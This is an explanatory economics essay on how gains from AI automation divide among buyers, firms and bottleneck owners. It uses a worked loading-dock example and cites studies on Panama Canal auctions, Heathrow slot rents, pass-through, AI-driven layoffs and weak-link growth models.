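# Who captures the gains when AI automation runs into fixed bottlenecks

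## Gains, rents and bottlenecks: the terms and a worked example

Artificial intelligence (AI) makes some parts of production much cheaper and leaves others as scarce as before. Software can plan a delivery route in milliseconds, but the truck still needs road space, a driver's hours and somewhere to unload. Economists call an input a bottleneck when production cannot do without it and its supply cannot grow quickly, so it limits total output. Advanced chips, electricity connections, land, building permits and a person's attention can all be bottlenecks. If AI cuts the cost of everything around one of them, output may hardly rise. There is still a saving, which may reach buyers as lower prices, stay with the firms that automated, go to the owner of the bottleneck, or be lost in waiting time.

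Business writers often expect the bottleneck's owner to capture the gains from automation. In *AI doesn’t end scarcity. It relocates it*, Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) describe a logistics platform that prices every route instantly while trucks idle in line at a single loading dock. They argue that value moves to the bottleneck and goes to whoever holds it. A numerical example of the dock shows that their claim is true under some rules of access and false under others.

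### A dock that is already full

Many competing carriers bring goods into a city through one dock. The dock can take up to 100 shipments a day and costs nothing to run. Handling a shipment costs the carrier 60. Buyers' demand is P = 160 − Q, where Q is the number of shipments a day and P is the price at which buyers buy exactly that many. The keenest buyer would pay almost 160 for a shipment, the next slightly less, and the hundredth would pay 60.

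At first, the price is 60 and the dock is just full. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay, added up over all buyers. Here the difference falls steadily from 100 on the first shipment to zero on the hundredth, so the total is the area of a triangle, ½ × 100 × 100, or 5,000 a day. Carriers only cover their costs. A place at the dock has no market value yet, because a shipment that sells for 60 also costs 60 to handle.

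Now AI cuts the handling cost to 20. If the dock had room, carriers would undercut one another until the price reached 20. But the dock is full. A carrier that cut its price to 50 would attract more buyers but could not bring in any extra shipments for them, and it can fill its places at 60 anyway. So the price stays at 60, which is 40 above cost. Over 100 shipments a day, that gap is worth 4,000 a day.

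That 4,000 is a scarcity rent, which is income an owner receives because an input is scarce, above what is necessary to keep the input in use. The dock costs nothing to run, so the full 4,000 is rent. Handling and dock space are complementary inputs, meaning that each becomes more valuable when the other becomes cheaper or more plentiful. This is why the value of a place at the dock rose from zero to 40 even though AI did not change the dock itself.

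Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one per cent. At a price of 60, a one per cent rise would reduce demand for the carriers' services from 100 shipments to 99.4, so the elasticity of demand is 0.6, ignoring the minus sign. The elasticity of supply of dock space is zero because the number of places stays at 100 whatever the price, and that is why the cost cut does not change the price.

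### Who receives the 4,000

Suppose the dock's owner sells access. Carriers will bid up to 40 for a place, because at any lower fee they still make money on the shipment. The owner collects 4,000 a day, the carriers once again only cover their costs, and buyers pay 60 as before.

The Panama Canal auctions part of its capacity. Most ships book ahead at published rates, but the canal authority keeps three slots a day for auction and can add cancelled bookings to them. In late August 2026 the South Korean company SK Gas bid $5.3 million for one crossing (Chirls 2026, *$5.3 million a new record for Panama Canal transit*). The median auction price between October 2025 and February 2026 had been about $55,000. *Panama Canal Chief* (LaRocco 2026) gives a higher normal range of $135,000 to $140,000 before the war with Iran, but the record was still nearly forty times that. The canal's administrator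 told LaRocco that as many as 18 ships had bid for one slot, compared with the usual two or three.

Shipping had not become cheaper, but the war had redirected the gas trade, more ships were arriving without a booking, and drought restrictions were coming. The gap between what a crossing was worth and what it cost opened because demand rose, whereas in the dock example it opens because costs fall. An owner who auctions access collects the gap in either case. The record is a poor guide to the canal's average income, however, because ships with a reservation paid the published charges and their operators kept any value above that.

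If the carriers instead hold the places themselves, by custom or by permit, and pay nothing for them, they keep the 40 on every shipment. Airlines are in roughly this position at London's Heathrow Airport, where the runways operate close to full capacity and airlines hold their take-off and landing slots indefinitely. Airlines also sell slots to one another, and the prices can be used to estimate the rent, because a sensible buyer pays no more than the extra profit it expects the slot to earn. Grant Thornton's *Slot Transaction Analysis to Estimate Economic Profit at Heathrow Airport* (2026), which the accountancy firm wrote for Britain's aviation regulator, estimates this profit from eight sales between 2014 and 2024. It spreads each price over the years in which the buyer might expect to recover it, then divides by the number of passengers. The median was between £16 and £29 a passenger,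 or 6 to 12 per cent of an economy fare, depending on the number of years and the rate of return. Grant Thornton regards slot prices as a likely upper bound, since a buyer may also be paying for strategic position, and declines to generalise from eight sales to the whole airport.

The airlines dispute that they earn such a rent. IAG's *Empirical Tests of Scarcity Rents at Heathrow* (2026), from the owner of British Airways, reports no material rent in airline hands. IAG reasons that a large premium would show up in profits, costs, how full the aircraft are, or fares after airport charges, and it finds no trace in any of them. Grant Thornton's *Airline profitability* (2026), a companion study for the same regulator, replies that an airline can spend its rent on keeping weak routes open, so the money never appears as reported profit. The firm concludes that scarcity rents are likely present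 at Heathrow but that their size and recipient are uncertain. Both sides have money at stake, because expansion may require higher airport charges and airlines that earn a rent can absorb more of them.

If the dock owner starts charging 25 for each place, the carriers pay 2,500 a day and keep 1,500, and buyers still pay 60. Grant Thornton describes the same limiting case for airlines, in which the charge comes out of the rent and fares do not change as long as capacity strictly binds and the rent exceeds the charge. When capacity is not binding, the share of a cost change that reaches buyers depends on competition and has to be calculated separately.

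Not every carrier that holds a place gains. A place that yields 40 a day yields 14,600 a year, and an investor who wants a 10 per cent return would pay about 146,000 for a permanent right to it. A carrier that buys in at that price earns only an ordinary return, because the rent has already gone, as a lump sum, to whichever carrier held the place when handling became cheap.

In the last case, access is free and trucks enter in order of arrival. A carrier then makes 40 on each shipment, less the cost of waiting. While waiting costs less than 40, sending one more truck is profitable, so the line lengthens until the fuel, the driver's hours and the delay add up to 40. At that point the carriers are no better off than before the automation, nor are the buyers, who still pay 60, and the owner collects nothing. The 4,000 a day is spent on waiting. Economists call such a loss dissipation, a term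 that also covers gains lost in duplicated effort or rivalry, as when carriers buy spare trucks just to hold a place in line. *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (Barzel, 1974) is the classic treatment of waiting as a kind of price, one that nobody receives. The loss is total only if waiting costs every carrier the same; a carrier with cheaper drivers or more patient customers keeps a little of the gain.

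Selling and queuing can happen at the same time. Chirls reports that ships that reached the Panama Canal without a reservation in August 2026 waited up to 11 days. The auction price reflected the value of skipping that wait.

### A wider dock

If the city enlarges the dock after the cost cut, the price can fall, because carriers must find buyers for the extra places.

| Shipments the dock takes a day | Price | Gap per shipment | Value of the gap a day | Buyers' gain a day | Total gain if none is wasted |
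|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 120 | 40 | 20 | 2,400 | 2,200 | 4,600 |
| 140 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4,800 | 4,800 |

At 120 shipments, buyers pay 20 less for each of the original 100, saving them 2,000 in total. The 20 extra shipments go to people who value them at between 40 and 60 and pay 40, which adds 200 to buyers' gains. At 140 shipments, the price has fallen to the handling cost, the dock is no longer a bottleneck, and the whole gain goes to buyers.

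The last column hardly changes. Widening the dock from 100 to 140 adds only 800 a day to the total, but it transfers 4,000 a day from whoever held the gap to the buyers. If the enlargement costs more than 800 a day, it is a poor investment for the city as a whole but still an excellent one for buyers who do not have to pay for it. If access is free and the gap is wasted in a queue, widening the dock adds the full 4,800 a day to the total.

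With each step down the table, the income of an owner who sells access falls, from 4,000 a day to 2,400 and then to nothing. The owner therefore has no reason to build berths and some reason to close them. If only 70 places were on sale, the price to buyers would be 90, each place would sell for 70 and the owner would earn 4,900 a day. The example ignores this incentive by assuming that the dock always runs full.

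Airport economists expect the same transfer when a runway opens. SEO Economic Research's *Strategic fit scarcity rents and airport charges* argues that in sufficiently competitive markets, new capacity at Heathrow or Gatwick would bring in new airlines, reduce fares and shift rent from airlines to passengers. But a new runway does little to reduce fares on a route where one airline still has no competitors.

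### What the example leaves out

The dock is already full when the cost falls. If it had started with room for 120, the price would have dropped from 60 to 40 before the dock filled, and only the rest of the saving would have become rent. The middle row of the table also describes that case. The slack in a bottleneck at the start therefore determines how much buyers gain before its owner gains anything.

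The example also has only one bottleneck. If the city had just enough customs officers to clear 100 shipments a day, widening the dock would not let more shipments through, and the dock's owner and whoever controlled customs clearance would compete for the same 40. Demand in the example is also known and fixed. If buyers came to value every shipment at 20 more, the price would rise to 80 and the gap to 60, even with no further automation.

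The single-market example also leaves out what people do with the money they save. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an entire economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. In that model, cheaper automation raises the rent on the fixed good only if people spend less in total on the automated good, which leaves them more to bid for the fixed one. If they buy so much more of the automated good that their total spending on it rises, the rent falls. This result does not overturn the dock example, because the dock is an input to shipments, whereas the fixed good in the model is something households buy alongside the automated good. But it does count against any general rule that automation must enrich the owners of scarce things.

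Song also distinguishes two cases for compute, the processing capacity on which AI runs. When better technology lets a fixed stock of machines do ever more work and demand does not grow, the rent on the machines falls almost to zero in the simulations. The rent lasts when the machines impose a hard ceiling on output and demand stays high enough to reach it. The dock as described is a hard ceiling. If AI could also schedule arrivals so that the same berths took 140 shipments, the rent would disappear without any construction.

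### Nature, building time and law

So far, "fixed" has meant only that the dock takes 100 shipments today. A supply can be fixed because nature provides no more of it, because more takes years to build, or because a rule forbids more. The Panama Canal has faced all three limits, each for a different length of time.

The canal's natural limit is rain. The locks run on fresh water from lakes, and rainfall between May and September 2026 was 25 per cent below average, according to La Prensa's *Canal de Panamá prevé iniciar en 2028 la construcción del embalse* (2026). In November the canal was offering 34 crossings a day. Higher bids can't increase rainfall, but the authority saves about 1.2 billion litres of water a day through measures at the locks.

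More water storage would help, but it is slow to build. The authority plans a reservoir on the Indio River, with construction starting in 2028 and operation in 2032. La Prensa reports that it would let the canal sustain between 36 and 40 crossings a day and supply drinking water to more than half of Panama's people. Until then, the number of crossings is about as fixed as a natural limit. But because this limit depends on construction time, investors can estimate when the rent from it will end.

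For years, though, the obstacle was a 2006 statute that barred the canal from building reservoirs outside its traditional watershed, and the Indio lies outside it. ENR's *Panama Supreme Court Overturns Law That Blocked Canal Reservoir* (2024) reports that the court struck the statute down in July 2024. The ruling removed the legal limit at once, but construction time then became the limit, with eight years still to run. The project may still face legal limits. Reuters' *Panama Communities Challenge Canal Expansion Project in Supreme Court* (2025) describes a new case from communities that would have to move. The reservoir would affect some 2,500 people, and a rule that holds back supply may protect people like them. Such a rule also creates a rent that a court or legislature can end, which gives those who earn the rent a reason to defend the rule.

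Demand, like supply, becomes more flexible over time. ABC News' *Villagers are wary of plans to dam a river* reports that some companies looked for other routes during the canal's previous drought, and that demand had fallen by the time the restrictions ended. In August 2026 the container line ONE dropped three of its services through the canal. Carriers at the dock would also move their business if another port could serve the city. They might pay 40 a place this month, but not for the years it would take them to move.

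## How competition divides a cost cut between firms and buyers

Buyers gained nothing from cheaper handling at the full dock because no carrier could bring in an extra shipment. In most markets, however, firms can expand at least a little, and competition then makes them pass some of a cost cut on to buyers through lower prices. The share they pass on is called pass-through. Under perfect competition, where no firm is large enough to influence the price, pass-through depends only on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price.

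Suppose every firm's cost per unit falls by an amount equal to 1 per cent of the price, and call the pass-through ρ. The price falls by ρ per cent, so buyers want e_D × ρ per cent more, where e_D is the size of the elasticity of demand. Sellers keep the remaining 1 − ρ. To them this is as good as a price rise of that size, so they offer e_S × (1 − ρ) per cent more, where e_S is the elasticity of supply. The market clears only if the two increases are equal, and setting e_D × ρ equal to e_S × (1 − ρ) gives:

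ρ = e_S / (e_S + e_D)

The elasticity of demand at the dock was 0.6. If the elasticity of supply, e_S, were also 0.6, buyers would receive half of a small cost cut, and if it were 5.4, they would receive nine tenths. When firms can expand without limit at the same cost, e_S is infinite and pass-through is one, because any firm that kept its price above cost would lose its customers to a cheaper rival. When capacity is fixed, e_S and pass-through are both zero. Supply usually responds more over years than over weeks, so buyers may receive little of a cost cut at first and most of it later.

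### One seller, or a few

A monopolist also passes on part of a cost cut, since a lower cost makes extra sales more profitable. But to sell more, it must lower the price on everything it sells. With the dock's demand curve, P = 160 − Q, and a cost of c per shipment, the monopolist earns the most profit at a price of (160 + c)/2. The price therefore falls by half of any cost cut, as it does with any straight-line demand curve.

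With a few rivals, the result lies between monopoly and perfect competition. In the standard Cournot model, each seller chooses how much to sell, taking the others' quantities as given. With n identical sellers and straight-line demand, pass-through is n/(n + 1). The table applies this formula to the fall in handling cost from 60 to 20, assuming the dock has room for everyone.

| Sellers | Price before | Price after | Pass-through | Buyers' gain a day | Sellers' gain a day |
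|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 90 | 1/2 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 93 | 67 | 2/3 | 2,133 | 2,133 |
| 4 | 80 | 48 | 4/5 | 3,072 | 1,536 |
| Very many | 60 | 20 | 1 | 4,800 | 0 |

The monopolist passes on half of the cut but gets two thirds of the gain, because it earns a larger margin on more shipments. It brings in only 70 shipments a day, and two sellers bring in 93, so a dock with 100 places would not fill in either case and a place would have no scarcity value. A concentrated industry can therefore keep a gain that would go to the bottleneck's owner if the industry were competitive.

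*Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2013) puts all these cases into one framework. Its measure of market power is θ, which is 0 under perfect competition, 1 under monopoly and 1/n for n Cournot sellers. For a small cost cut and a constant θ, buyers' gain divided by sellers' gain is ρ / (1 − (1 − θ)ρ), where ρ is the pass-through rate. With two sellers, θ is 1/2 and ρ is 2/3, so the two sides gain equally, as in the table.

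In their framework, pass-through also depends on the shape of demand. If the elasticity of demand is 3 at every price, a monopolist with a constant cost per unit lowers its price by 1.50 for each 1 that its cost falls, and still earns more because it sells so much more. The figure of one half comes from assuming straight-line demand, so knowing the number of firms is not enough to work out pass-through.

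All of this assumes costs fall for every seller at once. If a single carrier automated while hundreds of others still had a handling cost of 60, the price would stay at 60 and that carrier would keep 40 on each shipment until the others copied it.

### What innovators have kept in the past

Imitation of this kind has historically left innovators with very little. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) used data on the US non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations. They captured around 7 per cent of the value at first, but that share then shrank by about 20 per cent a year. At a discount rate of 9 per cent, for example, a permanent saving of $1 a year is worth about $11.10 today, and the innovator's share is worth about $0.24, or 2.2 per cent of the total.

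The 2.2 per cent estimate covers a whole economy over half a century, so it is an average over industries with very different degrees of competition. It also includes only innovators' gains, so it leaves out the gain to a landowner in a hot city whose plot became more valuable because of air conditioning.

The best evidence on buyers' gains from generative AI comes from surveys. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT for one month for a sum of money. The researchers showed each person one sum, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. The proportion who refuse at each sum gives a demand curve, and the area under it up to $500 is the average value of a month's access. Anyone who gives up the tools also stops paying for them, so the answers measure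 consumer surplus, the value left after subtracting the price.

The average value per user was $124.50 a month. For 115 million adult users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen reports $183 billion from a July 2026 survey. The increase since March came from growth in the number of users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

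Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with worldwide consumer revenue of about $14.2 billion in 2025 and conclude that users capture most of the benefit. They cite Nordhaus in support, though they give his figure as around 3 per cent. An earlier estimate by two of the same economists, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), has a similar ratio, with $97 billion of surplus in 2024 against roughly $7 billion of US revenue. The $14.2 billion is a mid-2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner, so it is only roughly comparable with a surplus measured in 2026.

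The size of the surplus depends heavily on a minority of users. The median user in March 2026 would have given up access for about $11. If everyone valued the tools at that amount, the annual total would be about $16 billion, close to the revenue figure. An average is the right basis for a total, but this one depends heavily on people who said they would refuse large sums, including the 12 per cent who refused even $500. The $500 cap understates the value for anyone who meant it. But the choice was hypothetical, so some users may have refused sums they would accept in practice.

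### Price wars and fees among the sellers of AI

Users' large surplus may also come partly from prices that do not cover the full cost of AI. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe the market for large general-purpose models in November 2024 as close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers undercut one another until price equals the cost of serving one more customer. Many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their variable costs. The leading models performed almost equally well, and xAI had entered the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent over roughly 20 months.

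Korinek and Vipra nevertheless expect a strong pull towards concentration. A developer must pay for training before it sells anything, and the computing cost of the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Selling at variable cost recovers none of that money, so developers in a lasting price war need either investors willing to fund losses or fewer rivals. A laboratory with a better model may also use it to build the next one faster, which would widen its lead. But the market is also growing and can support more firms. Korinek and Vipra's September 2023 draft described a market dominated by one firm. Their description changed completely in 14 months, and the later version is now two years old.

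A supplier that became dominant could collect the gain through more than one kind of fee. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a monopolist that charges businesses a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee for the right to use it. Suppose a firm pays workers 15 for each of 1,000 tasks a month. The monopolist can charge up to 15 a task, or 15,000 a month, before workers become less expensive. If a regulator caps the usage fee at 5, the firm saves 10,000 a month, but the monopolist can take that saving with an access fee of 10,000. The monopolist still receives 15,000 a month, as long as the firm's sales do not change.

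A usage fee adds to the cost of every unit and so raises the price. An access fee does not change the cost of an extra unit, but it discourages firms from entering the market and so reduces variety. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that regulating both fees, together with policies that help displaced workers move into other jobs, can raise national welfare.

Their model treats AI as an import, so all income from fees leaves the country. They argue that this also approximates a country whose AI companies' profits do not circulate widely at home. If the profits do circulate or the government taxes them, the fees are partly a transfer within the country, though they still raise prices and deter entry.

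It is less clear whether expensive AI protects the workers it competes with. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model AI as a perfect substitute for certain workers, whose wages therefore follow the price of AI. A monopolist's high price slows adoption, so those wages fall less than they would under competition, but the economy produces less and the total gain is smaller. Athey and Scott Morton identify conditions under which displaced workers lose twice, first when AI becomes cheap enough to replace them and again when its supplier raises the price. The difference lies in how firms respond to the higher price. If they keep more workers, expensive AI supports wages. If they have automated completely and do not switch back, the higher price creates no jobs for the displaced workers, who also pay more as consumers.

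### Concentration among the firms that use AI

Even if AI is cheap, consumers receive the full saving only if the firms that use it compete. Large firms have an advantage at first because adoption has a fixed cost, which they can spread over more sales. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) model this cost in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. In their model, when AI becomes cheaper, firms that already use it produce more cheaply and gain market share, which raises concentration. But smaller firms also begin to adopt it and win back some of that share.

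In the model, the first effect is stronger while few firms use AI, and the second is stronger once more firms do. Firooz and colleagues set the model's parameters to match US data and find that concentration peaks when around 15 per cent of firms have adopted AI. The current US rate is about 18 per cent, so they expect further adoption to reduce concentration.

The paper's evidence from actual industries is consistent with this account but does not prove it. The paper uses the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills as a proxy for adoption, and compares fewer than a hundred industries using sales data from listed companies. Between 2010 and 2018, in industries where that share grew by one standard deviation more, the largest firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more. Between 2019 and 2025 the difference was 0.1 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.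 The link between AI and concentration has disappeared, as it would near a peak, but it has not yet turned negative. The estimate that the peak is at 15 per cent comes only from the model, and actual adoption is 18 per cent, so a modest error could mean that the economy has not yet reached the peak.

Markups, the gap between price and cost, could rise even if concentration fell. Firooz and colleagues find that markups rose more in industries that adopted more AI, both before and after 2019. In their model, when adoption spreads because AI improves or becomes cheaper, the average markup keeps rising even after concentration starts to fall. Adopters in the model lower their prices by less than their costs fall, so they keep part of the saving.

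### When displaced workers are also customers

These calculations hold buyers' incomes fixed, but workers who lose their jobs to AI are also buyers. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model an economy where each automating firm keeps its whole cost saving but bears only part of the fall in demand it causes.

In a hypothetical industry of seven identical firms, a worker costs 100 per task and AI costs 30, so automating a task saves 70. The displaced worker loses 100 in income but recovers 30 through a new job or benefits, for a net loss of 70. Workers spend half their income on this industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales for each automated task. The firms share total sales equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only 5, and its six rivals together lose the other 30.

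Automation also becomes harder as it proceeds. Suppose the cost of integrating one more task rises steadily from 0 for the easiest to 100 for the hardest. Each firm automates until that cost reaches 70 − 5 = 65, or 65 per cent of its tasks. If the firms could decide together, they would subtract the full 35 of lost sales rather than 5, and stop at 35 per cent. Profit per task would then be about 6 higher than with no automation, compared with less than 2 higher at 65 per cent. Firms that foresee this still automate 65 per cent of their tasks, because that is each firm's best choice whatever the others do.

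More competition makes the problem worse in this model. With very many firms, each ignores almost all of the lost sales and automates 70 per cent of its tasks, while a monopolist would bear the whole loss and stop at 35 per cent.

The result depends on strong assumptions. In the basic version, automation does not change how much a firm produces, so a cost cut cannot lower prices by increasing supply, just as it could not at the full dock. Prices fall only because customers have less to spend. Anyone whose income has not fallen can buy the same goods for less, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not count that gain because they add up only profits and wages in money terms. They acknowledge the omission in an extension where AI raises output.

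They also assume that displaced workers do not fully recover their income and that owners spend nothing in the industry. Earlier studies of laid-off workers find large and lasting losses of earnings. But if automation moved people into better-paid jobs, the same reasoning would imply that firms automate too little. Owners' spending could also make up for the workers' lost spending. In the example without integration costs, this would require owners to spend at least half their profits on the industry's own products, which is unlikely if those are everyday goods and the owners are rich.

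The most serious objection is that owners who receive more income and save much of it push interest rates down, which encourages other people to borrow and invest. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that in an economy without frictions, this extra borrowing and investment would replace the lost demand and leave no case for a corrective tax. They argue that this mechanism fails when interest rates are already near zero, or when displaced workers cannot borrow against future earnings.

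*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models an economy with saving, investment and a central bank. As in *The AI Layoff Trap*, workers spend more of their income than owners do, and each firm ignores the demand it destroys by automating. Automation can cause a slump if policy does not respond, but it produces a boom if the central bank maintains full employment. In the boom, workers eventually consume more because output grows by more than their share of it shrinks. The central bank may struggle to maintain full employment. Real wages have to fall at first, and since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise. Later, weak spending by workers may require an interest rate below zero. Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting a slump.

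By the end of 2025, job cuts had not reached the scale the argument requires. US employers announced more than a million job cuts that year and cited AI in about 55,000 of them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their result as a structural vulnerability and do not claim that a crisis is under way.

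## Why income shifts to the input that stays scarce

Every shipment needs exactly one place at the dock, and no amount of cheap handling can make up for not having one. Most production is less rigid. A firm short of office space can spend more on software for remote work, and a farm short of land can use more fertiliser. When one input becomes abundant, the income of the other depends largely on how easily the two can replace each other.

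Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms increase the ratio of one input to another when its relative price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose an automated input becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to a fixed one. If the elasticity is 0.5, firms use only 0.5 per cent more of the automated input for each unit of the fixed one, so they spend relatively less on it. If the elasticity is 2, they use 2 per cent more and spend relatively more on it. When the elasticity is below one (at the dock it is zero), each input is a weak link, because plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

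### A tenfold increase in one input

Let X be the amount of an automated input and B the amount of a bottleneck, both equal to 1 at the start. With an elasticity of 0.5, and both inputs equally important, output is:

Y = 1/(1/X + 1/B)

At first output is 0.50. If AI raises X to 10 while B stays at 1, output rises to 1/(0.1 + 1), or 0.91. Output cannot exceed 1, however large X becomes.

If firms compete for both inputs, each unit earns what one more unit would add to output. For B that is (Y/B)², which rises from 0.25 to 0.83. For X it is (Y/X)², which falls from 0.25 to about 0.008, so ten units of X together earn 0.08. With an elasticity of 2, the formula becomes Y = (√X + √B)²/8, where the 8 keeps starting output at 0.50.

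| | Output | Income of B | Income of X | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| X = 10, elasticity 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 91% |
| X = 10, elasticity 2 | 2.17 | 0.52 | 1.65 | 24% |

B's owner gains in both cases, because more X makes B more productive. But when X can easily substitute for B, output more than quadruples and most of the extra income goes to the suppliers of X. Forecasting that a scarce input will earn more is therefore much safer than forecasting that its share of total income will rise, because the share rises only if the elasticity of substitution is below one.

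With an elasticity of 0.5, the suppliers of X provide ten times as much and earn a third of what they did before. They would have gained if X had started as the scarcer input. For example, raising X from 0.1 to 1 increases its total income from 0.08 to 0.25. In general, more X reduces X's total income once B's share of income exceeds the elasticity of substitution. Both are 0.5 at the start of the example, so X's income is already at its peak.

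The only buyers in the example are people spending what they earn from X and B, so each gains from cheap X only to the extent that they earn income from B.

### Weak links in the American economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) extends this reasoning from two inputs to all the tasks in an economy. In the model, every task is essential, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. Either a machine or a person can do a task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper.

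Progress in machines then has two opposite effects on capital's share of income. When machines get better at tasks they already do, those tasks become cheap and their share of income shrinks, as the share of X does. When machines take over new tasks, capital's share grows. The switch itself doesn't raise productivity, because a firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving, while the worker hardly does.

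Jones and Tonetti use this model to account for total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital and labour do not explain. It grew by 1.2 per cent a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Capital's share of income averaged 35 per cent, so this faster improvement added about 1.3 points to annual productivity growth. Improvement in human performance and all other factors together subtracted about 0.1 points.

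They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. By 2023, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, compared with the actual 42 per cent, and the economy would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become nearly free, and almost all income would have gone to the people doing the rest.

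That estimate depends on knowing which tasks machines did in each decade, and no statistical office records this. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far each was automated over time. For private business, the automated share rises from about a third in 1950 to about four fifths in 2023. If the true pace was half as fast, the measured advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case. With the original pace and an elasticity of 0.1, the loss is 57 per cent.

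Computers provide a more direct check. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, while the price of computing has collapsed. If the elasticity were high, computers' share of income should have soared. Instead, it rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. An elasticity below one predicts the fall, and the earlier rise shows that an input can become cheaper and still gain share for some years while firms find new uses for it. The figures come from a 2024 data release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

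### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much output would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If those tasks now receive a share s of all income and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

In the example with X and B, s and σ are both 0.5, so unlimited X would double output from 0.5 to 1. A tenfold increase in X would deliver four fifths of that gain. Software receives about 2 per cent of US income, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2 per cent if the elasticity were also 0.5.

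When software becomes unlimited, the owners of other inputs gain more than the whole increase in output. In an economy that produces 100, software earns 2 and other inputs earn 98. Unlimited software raises output to 102, but its price falls to zero, so the other inputs earn all 102. Their owners gain 4, of which 2 is extra output and 2 is income that software used to earn.

The 2 per cent share is open to question because Jones and Tonetti support it with the size of the publishing industry, which includes software companies but leaves out programmers who work for banks or manufacturers. If the true share were 4 per cent, the gain would be about 4 per cent, which is still small. The elasticity matters more, especially for a broad category such as all cognitive work, which they assign a third of income. The table applies their formula to several elasticities.

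| Elasticity | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.61 | 3% | 89% |
| 0.83 | 10% | 624% |

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Studies of substitution between capital and labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. But those studies allow machines to take over tasks from people, which makes substitution look easier, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. Models of AI-driven growth typically use higher values, between 0.5 and 0.67, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That paper uses a baseline of 0.61 and a range from 0 to 0.83. Within that range, unlimited cognitive work could add nothing to output or multiply it sevenfold.

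### How long people remain the weak links

The calculation for unlimited software holds everything else constant, so it leaves out discoveries that better software might bring. Jones and Tonetti add these in a second model, where automation produces new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would be with steady growth (19 per cent in an earlier draft). If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

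Who receives the income also depends on whether there are tasks that only people can do. If machines eventually do every task, capital's share of income rises to 100 per cent. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, capital's share eventually falls to zero, because machines have made the other 97 per cent almost free. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, capital's share settles at around 36 per cent. Under the historical pattern, growth is virtually the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from decades of growth figures which case applies.

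Critics object mainly to the speed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Real innovators would concentrate on the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest, and if they succeed, the high scarcity rent that attracted them helps to end the scarcity. Coey also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, because slow growth in human labour is the main drag on growth in the model. AI could also change relationships that Jones and Tonetti estimate from past data, such as how much research effort a new idea takes. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them into a model.

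Some models combine weak links with faster automation. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy where AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes explosive within six years, and bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tasks that are hard to automate but identifies another possible limit. Nobody yet knows whether the computing power that experiments need grows in proportion to the size of the largest training runs, but if it does, better software alone cannot set off an explosion.

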